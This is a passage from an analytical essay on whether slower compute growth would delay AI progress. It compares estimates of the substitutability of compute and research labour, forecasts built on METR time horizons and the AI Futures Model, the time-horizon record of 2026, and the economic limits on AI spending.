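Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. When they counted all research compute as the input, they found an elasticity of 2.58.

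A second version of the estimate replaces research compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Frontier models have grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments or can learn enough from small ones.

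The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct measure of research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI, but Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply that research compute was about nine times training compute. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both results. The near-frontier estimate is especially weak because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, their assumption itself makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

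Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute need not tightly limit progress. Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which, if it applied to AI research, would limit that research to about six times its present speed. Davidson replies that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, far less than it would with automated research. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, since companies have time to reorganise.

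AIs that do research could be smarter and faster than human researchers, as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Researchers that good could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small runs. Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 times the present speed is implausible, and that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1.

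Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. K then grows along with A, even if the number of chips is fixed.

This argument fails if researchers need experiments near the frontier. Better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, so a test that uses a hundredth of that model's compute needs as much compute as before. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This answer is strong for the world as a whole but weaker for the leading companies, whose own compute has grown nearly as fast as their training runs in recent years.

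Epoch AI also cites direct testimony that large experiments matter, from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, but not strong enough to rule out a rapid acceleration. Davidson himself gives only a 10% to 40% chance that better software could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

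AI companies pay very high salaries to attract researchers, and those researchers still want more compute. This suggests that a little more of either input would still help today, which makes an elasticity of substitution near zero between the two hard to believe for small changes. But we can't infer much from it about what a hundredfold increase in research labour would do.

### How far AI already speeds up research

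The best outside evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's estimate that, in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* provides less direct evidence from contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The share of working days on which they added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. However, writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both rapidly adding compute.

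A one-time increase in research productivity would not offset a slowdown for long. If productivity doubled just as E stopped growing in the worked example, the next ten years would bring as much progress as 2.6 years at the old pace, instead of 2.1. To keep A growing 3.5-fold a year with β = 1, AI would have to multiply research productivity by 3.5 every year.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises the productivity of AI research. If each point raised productivity by at least 15%, progress would accelerate without growth in compute or staff. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and there are signs that the effect is increasing. A 3.5-fold gain in efficiency adds about five points to the index, which would raise productivity about 1.5-fold at 9% a point and twofold at 15%.

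In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models two ways that better AI helps research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI does vast amounts of some tasks, but the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. In the model, research accelerates with fixed chips and staff only if both improve fast enough.

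Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Growth can accelerate if the ratio is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and fades if the ratio is below 1. Pooling four estimates, he finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

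The capability condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli combines growth in METR's time horizon with data on how long research-like tasks take people, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. The resulting ratio is 3.45, but its interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he considers the inputs too uncertain to treat this figure as a probability.

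Small changes in the data would change the answer. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.55. If experiment compute counts as a research input alongside staff, the ratio is 0.80, using Tadepalli's alternative figure of 1.15 for input growth. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than all the other inputs combined.

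The model also leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli stresses, so even a ratio well above 1 would not show whether experiments become the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu show that once AI can fully replace human researchers, the outcome depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, research can accelerate on fixed chips whenever λ is greater than β. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. Ho and Whitfill estimate that this cuts the returns to research by about two-thirds, from 0.95 to roughly 0.3, far below 1. If the elasticity is less than 1, research can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

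AI researchers also run on chips. If the number of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments, at least until better algorithms reduce the computing power each researcher needs. Epoch AI adds that even millions of AI researchers may not speed up progress in proportion to their number, because someone has to divide and coordinate the work and combine the results.

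### When algorithms would offset a slowdown

The next table assumes that training compute had been growing fivefold a year and A 3.5-fold a year, and that training compute then stops growing. It compares the resulting growth in effective compute with the old rate of 17.5-fold a year.

| What happens to algorithms | Yearly gain in A | Share of the old pace |
|---|---:|---:|
| They speed up enough to offset the slowdown fully | 17.5 times | 100% |
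| They keep improving at the old rate | 3.5 times | 44% |
| They improve at the rate of the NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 times | 16% |
| Research input stops growing, with β = 1 | 1.3 times on average over ten years | 9% |

To fully offset slower compute growth, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, and keep doing so. They could plausibly reach that speed if METR's estimate is right and AI keeps getting better at research, but sustaining it would be much harder. With β = 1, λ = 1 and an elasticity of 0.83, even unlimited AI labour could hold that pace for only about 11 months before a fixed number of experiments began to slow it. At an elasticity of 0.71, that falls to about four months. Fully offsetting the slowdown for longer would require an elasticity of at least 1, or small experiments that need less and less compute but remain informative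 about frontier models.

Algorithmic progress would partly offset a slowdown in compute growth if AI labour kept increasing research output, or if developers could keep improving their data without much more compute. A partial offset seems the most likely result for the first few years, because AI is already speeding up research and algorithms have kept improving at fixed model sizes. Progress would still be slower than if compute also kept multiplying.

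Algorithmic progress would hardly make up for slower compute growth if most improvements require experiments at near-frontier scale, or if their benefits appear only in ever larger training runs. The slowdown in compute would then also slow the discovery of better methods. Even so, progress would not stop at once, because developers could still apply improvements they had already found but not yet used in a released model.

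## Forecasts that build in a compute slowdown

A forecaster needs a projection of future compute and a rule for converting compute into capability to estimate how much a slowdown would delay capability milestones. The best-known forecasts differ widely on both, and some leave one out.

### Repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov projected compute but not capability. He calculated that the roughly 2,000-fold gain in the speed of the largest training system from 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 more years to repeat once spending stopped rising.

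Nesov based the date of the break on cost. A system with 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and he estimated the cost of the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, a rise of about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure unaffordable unless AI had become far more valuable by then. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest slightly less than $770 billion in 2026.

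Nesov reached a milder estimate through his discussion with the commenter who started from chip output. He supposed that by 2050 the largest AI companies could invest three times the cost of the biggest projects of 2027 to 2029 each year, and that one training system could use two years of that investment. The system would then cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion, and the second 2,000-fold gain would arrive around 2045. That is about 1.55-fold growth a year, nearly the same as the commenter's estimate from chip output. He thinks growth would be uneven, with a bust in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower level.

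Another commenter thought the calculation too optimistic because chip companies fund research from chip sales, so chips may stop improving 1.4-fold a year if those sales stop growing. Nesov answered that advances in chipmaking take many years, so spending in the 2020s could still lead to better chips in the 2030s. He agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stopped improving. With flat spending and no better chips, compute would grow by a constant amount each year, which is the much slower path in the worked example.

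Training text could also run short. Mixture-of-experts models need more of it than ordinary ones. Nesov estimates that such a model, trained on the $140 billion system of 2028, would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, many of them of poor quality. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit. After that, another 2,000-fold increase in compute would improve pretraining by less than the last one did, unless developers found other data, such as video or model-generated text.

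### The lag before progress slows

One commenter did not expect progress to slow visibly until two or three years after compute growth slowed. The commenter also guessed that if companies froze both compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed.

The ideas equation from the previous section gives a way to check this guess. If algorithmic efficiency had been rising 3.5-fold a year when research input stopped growing, its growth rate would halve after

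0.8 ÷ β years,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 the lag is about ten months, and with β = 0.5 it is about 19 months. A lag of two to three years needs a β of only 0.27 to 0.4. The commenter's guess is therefore on the optimistic side, though the equation leaves out one of the reasons for it, which is that companies that stop expanding can learn to use their existing staff and chips better.

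### Time horizons in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues add dates for capability, which Nesov's calculation lacks, by deriving how fast METR's time horizon should grow for any path of compute. They find that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

They begin by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute, A × C. Let ε be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. Since A and C enter only as a product, a one percent gain in either has the same effect, and

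growth rate of Y = ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

The next assumption is that algorithms improve according to the ideas equation, with experiment compute, E, as the only research input. In the long run this gives

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

This step rules out a large part of the debate, because if research labour is never the constraint, no number of AI researchers can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their forecast as valid only until AI researchers start to speed up progress, if they ever do.

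They then assume that companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, R, so

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R.

For the proportion to stay fixed, the elasticity ε must be constant, so the horizon must follow a power law in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which would be a strange coincidence if ε had been changing. They tested this step separately by comparing Llama and Qwen models, and the results fitted fairly well apart from some flattening among the largest models.

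The published estimates allow a rough check of the whole formula. With ε at 0.454 and λ ÷ β at 0.95, the constant of proportionality is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models rose at almost the same rate, which implies a constant close to 1. The forecast uses the ratio from OpenAI's record, so an error in the Llama and Qwen slope would not affect it directly.

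Whitfill and colleagues' formula assumes that compute for research and compute for final training runs grow in constant proportion. They show that it also holds if the proportions change, as long as each use's share of compute matches its returns. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was far from that balance, with about nine times as much compute going to experiments and other research as to final training runs, so the formula does depend on the two growing together. A company that put a rising share of its chips into final runs could raise the horizon faster than the formula predicts, until the share stopped rising.

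They also assume that algorithmic progress adjusts at once to a new rate of compute growth. If λ = 1, the adjustment has a half-life of about six months when experiment compute grows fourfold a year, so ignoring it makes little difference. When experiment compute grows 1.4-fold a year, the half-life is about two years, so the forecast puts the slowdown in algorithmic progress somewhat too early.

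### Four years late, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues based their compute path on OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would grow after 2030 at the same rate as in the projection's last year, and that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this path, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

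If the old trend continued, AI agents would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029. On the slower path, they would reach that point in 2033. For an 80% success rate on one-month tasks, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the journey falls after the slowdown. Suppose that growth in the horizon drops to a fraction f of its old rate. A milestone that would have come x years after the break now takes x ÷ f years, so it is late by

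x × (1 ÷ f − 1).

If growth falls to a third of its old rate, each later milestone is delayed by twice the time originally expected between the slowdown and that milestone. A milestone due one year after the slowdown arrives two years late, one due after two years arrives four years late, and one due after three and a half years arrives seven years late. These are also the delays that Whitfill and colleagues find for one-week tasks at 50% success, one-month tasks at 50% and one-month tasks at 80%, respectively, though the match is approximate because growth on their path does not change in a single step.

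The same rule makes the forecast very sensitive to when the slowdown starts. If it started a year later in this simple version, each of these delays would shrink by two years. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. If that is right and the slowdown starts two years later than in the simple version, the four-year delay disappears and the seven-year delay falls to three.

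Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which the elasticity falls as compute grows, as the flattening among the largest Llama models might suggest. This raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each further step requires more compute, and with slower growth, each multiple of compute takes longer to reach, so the two effects compound. Whitfill and colleagues regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish in this way, but there is little evidence for the flattening.

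Their version with human researchers gives nearly the same result, and the small difference would disappear if companies also slowed their hiring. It still leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research, which could change the forecast most.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which does include AI labour. In the model, software improves through experiment compute, human researchers and AI systems that do part of the researchers' work. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the AI systems better at research. The main early milestone is an AI that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute this would take.

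Growth in compute and staff slows over time in this model because its builders expect limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. To work out how this affects the forecast, they compared the model with their earlier one for *AI 2027*. With median settings, superhuman coding arrives in January 2027 in the older model and in December 2031 in the new one.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
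|---|---:|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | about 1 year later |
| New estimates of other settings | about 1 year later |

Slower inputs therefore cause a delay of about a year, far less than the four to seven years in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. One reason is that most progress in the simulations comes from software, and AI labour produces some of that software progress. Another is that the model's builders expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The last few doublings then take little extra compute, so a slowdown has less time to cause a delay.

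This choice of shape matters more than the compute path. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, got a date of 2029 for the coding milestone with his own settings. When he replaced the accelerating curve with a plain exponential and kept the same compute forecast, the date moved to 2034. The exponential version gave 2030 when he used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models.

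### A tenfold cut in research compute

Models like these are poorly suited to forecasting the effects of a cut in compute, as opposed to slower growth. They usually multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current algorithms. A 2026 analysis that adapts the AI Futures Model shows why this method fails when a company suddenly loses nine-tenths of its research compute.

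Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute on its models and can add only 10 more in the next year. Over that year its algorithms become twice as efficient, averaging 1.5 times their old efficiency. The usual formula applies the doubled efficiency to all 110 units, including the 100 already used, and gives 2 × 110 = 220 units of effective compute. But a company can apply a better algorithm only to the compute it uses after finding it. Counted that way, the total is 100 + 10 × 1.5 = 115.

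Dividing the company's past compute by ten would be wrong in the other direction, because the company would still have its trained models and could keep improving them and use them in its research.

The analysis therefore adds up effective compute as the company spends it. If M is the total so far, T the rate of training compute and A the efficiency of algorithms, then

growth rate of M = A × T ÷ M.

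When T falls tenfold, progress immediately slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, because A keeps rising while M barely grows. If T then stays constant, M's growth rate settles at A's, which is lower than before because the company can run fewer experiments.

To find the lasting slowdown, compare two companies at the same level of M, one with a tenth of the other's compute. If the smaller one progresses N times more slowly, the formula implies that its algorithms are 10 ÷ N times as efficient. It has fewer experiments, which slows its research by 10^λ, and it has already found more of the available ideas, which slows it by a further (10 ÷ N)^β. Setting the product equal to N gives

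N = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β)).

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, progress is 5.6 times slower. If new ideas are very hard to find, so that β is large, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. If ideas don't get harder to find, only the loss of experiments matters, and the slowdown is 10^λ, or about 3.2 in this example.

Simulations with the full range of settings gave a median slowdown of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut made little difference. Uncertainty about the present rate of software progress accounts for most of the range. The next most important number is the value of experiment compute to research, which comes from a poll of AI researchers.

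The sixfold slowdown is relative to a company whose compute stays constant, so it multiplies the slowdown from ending growth. If constant compute had already reduced progress to a fifth of its old pace, a tenfold cut would reduce it to about a thirtieth. The analysis also treats all training as one continuous run, but developers sometimes have to start from scratch to use a new design. This would take longer for a company with little compute, so the true slowdown could be somewhat larger.

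### Fitting a curve to capability alone

Some forecasts predict a slowdown without mentioning compute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Such a curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. Their fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out.

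The S-curve fitted the data better than an exponential, with about a twelfth of the average squared error. But Ge and colleagues measured the error in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. This makes a model with a two-hour horizon count for far more than one with a two-minute horizon, so the fit depends mostly on a handful of models from the last year. METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. When all the data come from the rising left side of the curve, small changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously (METR).

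Ge and colleagues also explain how progress could plateau. They treat capability as the product of a base model and the reasoning skills that later training adds, each with its own S-curve. They prove that S-curves starting at different times can multiply into nearly exponential growth until the last one flattens. In their fit, base models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its turning point in June 2026. Growth would then end unless developers found another advance as important as reasoning.

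This is a reasonable account of how an exponential trend can come from a series of temporary gains, and chess programs and AI chips have both improved in that way. But the curve cannot show whether another gain is coming. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, call continued exponential growth plausible, and present their fit more as a warning about existing forecasts than as a forecast. Their curve also does not estimate the effect of a compute slowdown, because compute is not one of their inputs.

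The essay *METR Time Horizons* starts from a similar observation but predicts a milder slowdown. It estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, for the same reason.

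### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Path of compute | Assumption about algorithms | Delay or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55-fold a year to 2028, then 1.4-fold | none, since it projects only compute | next 2,000-fold gain takes 22 years instead of 6 |
| The same, revised in discussion | about 1.55-fold a year after 2028 | none | about 17 years instead of 6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projection, slower from about 2028 | improve in proportion to growth in experiment compute | one-month tasks 4 years later at 50% success, 7 years at 80% |
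| The same, with diminishing returns | as above | as above | one-week tasks 7 years later instead of 2 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | growth in compute and staff slows gradually | depend on experiments, people and AI labour | superhuman coding about 1 year later |
| Tenfold cut, 2026 analysis | falls to a tenth, then stays constant | benefit only later compute | progress about 6 times slower than with constant compute |
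| Ge and colleagues | not included | not included | horizon levels off after mid-2025, with no estimate of delay |

The delays are hard to compare because the milestones differ, but the forecasts disagree mainly about what drives research. The forecast with the longest delays to specific milestones assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. The one-year delay comes from a model in which AI does more and more of the research and long tasks get easier to master. Neither group of forecasters has data from a period of slow compute growth.

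### The time-horizon record in 2026

The time horizon grew faster in early 2026 than nearly anyone had forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and it reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low.

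The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also described capabilities as getting harder to measure. If the horizon grew more slowly in 2027, METR's current tasks would probably not show it.

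These results count strongly against the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the fitted turning point, so the curve's ceiling should be no more than about four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 was slightly above that, and the whole interval for Opus 4.6 lies above it. The version with separate curves for base models and reasoning has fit the results better because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. There is no sign so far of the plateau it predicts after that.

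METR's measurements have weaknesses, but these don't account for the growth in time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size shifts the date of a milestone by about five months. If a slowdown tripled the doubling time, the same error would shift it by over a year. METR may also have used more skilled people on harder tasks, a possible bias that he could not test and that might affect the doubling time too.

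Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the assumption of a constant elasticity over the whole record. It also makes the recent results more impressive, since the rise from GPT-5's two hours to Opus 4.6's twelve took place entirely in the harder range.

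### Compute and research speed in 2026

Compute has so far followed the fast part of every path in the table. On Nesov's trend, the largest system of 2026 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending, which with better chips would buy over four times as much computing power. However, Nesov also expected systems of this size to train models with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest publicly known training run is still Grok 4's, which used about an eighth of that.

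Compute growth has not yet slowed enough to test the central claim of Whitfill and colleagues, but their constant of proportionality does seem to have changed. Since 2023 the horizon has grown about sevenfold a year, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1.4, compared with roughly 1 in the data behind the forecast. Reasoning training may have provided a temporary boost, or AI labour may have become an input that the equation leaves out.

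The forecast's dates have become outdated faster than its equation. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, AI agents would complete one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) half the time by mid-2027. Even if the horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, they would reach this milestone by the end of 2027. The forecast does not have compute growth slowing until about 2028, so the four-year delay to this milestone would disappear. Later milestones, and the same tasks at 80% success, could still be delayed.

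The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in the same direction. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected slower growth in compute and staff to hold progress back. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

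By August the group no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to replacing a company's programmers. They added two other ways of setting the requirement, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

The largest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI alone makes progress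 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that a chance of under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The evidence for this acceleration has gaps. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and the 80% share is a judgement that METR calls very uncertain. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Still, the evidence comes directly from a leading company's research, and it conflicts with the assumption that experiment compute alone determines the pace.

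If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will automate AI research before any of the expected slowdowns in compute begins. A company would then reach 2028 with far more research labour than these forecasts assumed, and the setback from slower compute growth would depend mainly on whether that labour could replace experiments. If automation instead takes until the 2030s, the long delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast become much more plausible.

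## How firm the economic ceilings are, and how far off the physical bounds lie

Forecasts of a compute slowdown usually assume that AI spending will reach some maximum share of economic output. In 2018, for example, Carey put the ceiling for US government spending at 1% of American output. In dollars, that kind of limit rises if AI makes the economy larger, and companies can reach it sooner if AI revenue funds further expansion. If the limit rose fast enough, a lack of money might never slow compute growth, and the first lasting limit would be physical.

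### Revenue and compute at OpenAI and Anthropic

Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's expansion pays for itself, because compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments fund more compute. According to her figures, as reported by the newsletter Ben's Bites, OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) repeated the argument in July.

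In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord accepts the figures but doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue. If tripling compute tripled revenue, the elasticity would be almost exactly 1. Loss falls only as the 0.05 power of compute, and revenue also depends on competition, prices and how many new customers are left. It would be a strange coincidence if these factors combined to give an elasticity of 1, and continued to do so while developers moved from pretraining to reasoning models. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He does not believe ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

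The close match also depends on measuring compute in gigawatts. Because chips became more efficient, OpenAI's computing power grew about 16-fold over those two years while its revenue grew tenfold, which gives an elasticity of about 0.8.

Ord's reply matters less for the spending ceiling than for OpenAI's argument, because if revenue drives compute, spending can still rise as long as customers pay more. It mainly counts against buying compute first and relying on revenue to follow, which OpenAI is doing to some extent. If OpenAI's revenue tripled again in 2026, from an annual rate of $20 billion to $60 billion, it would earn about $36 billion over the year, and investors would have to cover the rest of its planned $50 billion of compute spending.

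Anthropic's accounts are better evidence, because the company published them when it applied to go public. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. The net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements.

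Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

Anthropic's revenue has so far kept up with its compute spending. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, slightly faster than compute spending has been growing. The operating loss was only 3% of revenue, so customers paid for nearly all of the company's operating costs, including rented compute.

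Anthropic is planning on much more growth. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, AP reports. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Revenue cannot outgrow the economy for long either. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue would pass that in a little over four years if it kept growing 4.7-fold a year. AI companies can grow for a while by taking over spending that now goes to workers and other businesses, but after that their revenue can rise only if total output does.

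### Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest each year so that households get the most benefit from consumption over time.

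The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes that automation rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Between the level C₀, where wider automation begins, and the level C₁, where AI can do everything,

share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(C₁ ÷ C₀),

where f₀ is the share automated at the start. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates the same additional share of tasks.

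The economic gain from each step nevertheless gets larger. In the model, tasks depend on one another, so the ones that people still do hold back the rest. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of tasks while people keep doing the others as before. With the model's default settings, the economy's combined labour is then multiplied by

(1 − f)^−1.54.

That figure is 1.7 when AI does 30% of tasks, 2.9 at 50% and about 35 at 90%. So, at least in this model, returns in money can rise even when returns in capability are logarithmic.

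With default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that AI that could do all work would capture much of the $50 trillion that workers now earn, so reaching that point sooner would be very valuable.

They also tried less favourable assumptions. Investment in 2025 barely changes when the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ten, as companies might if competitors share the benefits. If investors also see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, investment falls to about 15% of output, still far above the present share of almost 1%.

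Epoch AI does not believe these figures. It calls the model's enormous immediate investment unrealistic, partly because the model assumes that AI can replace any worker without robots or other equipment. It also calls the $25 trillion result dubious and notes that the model largely leaves out the time it takes to build factories and power plants. The model's planner also coordinates the whole economy, while real companies compete and may expect new regulations or taxes.

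Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main reason for the gap between modeled and actual spending, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This evidence seems weak, because nobody knows how much compute full automation would take, and the model's default planner is certain that enough compute will achieve it.

The model is too pessimistic in at least one respect, because it overstates the cost of rapid expansion. By its formula, adding chips at a rate of 100% of the existing stock per year costs ten times the ordinary price. The world's stock tripled in 2025, which requires a slightly higher rate, yet chip prices rose far less than tenfold.

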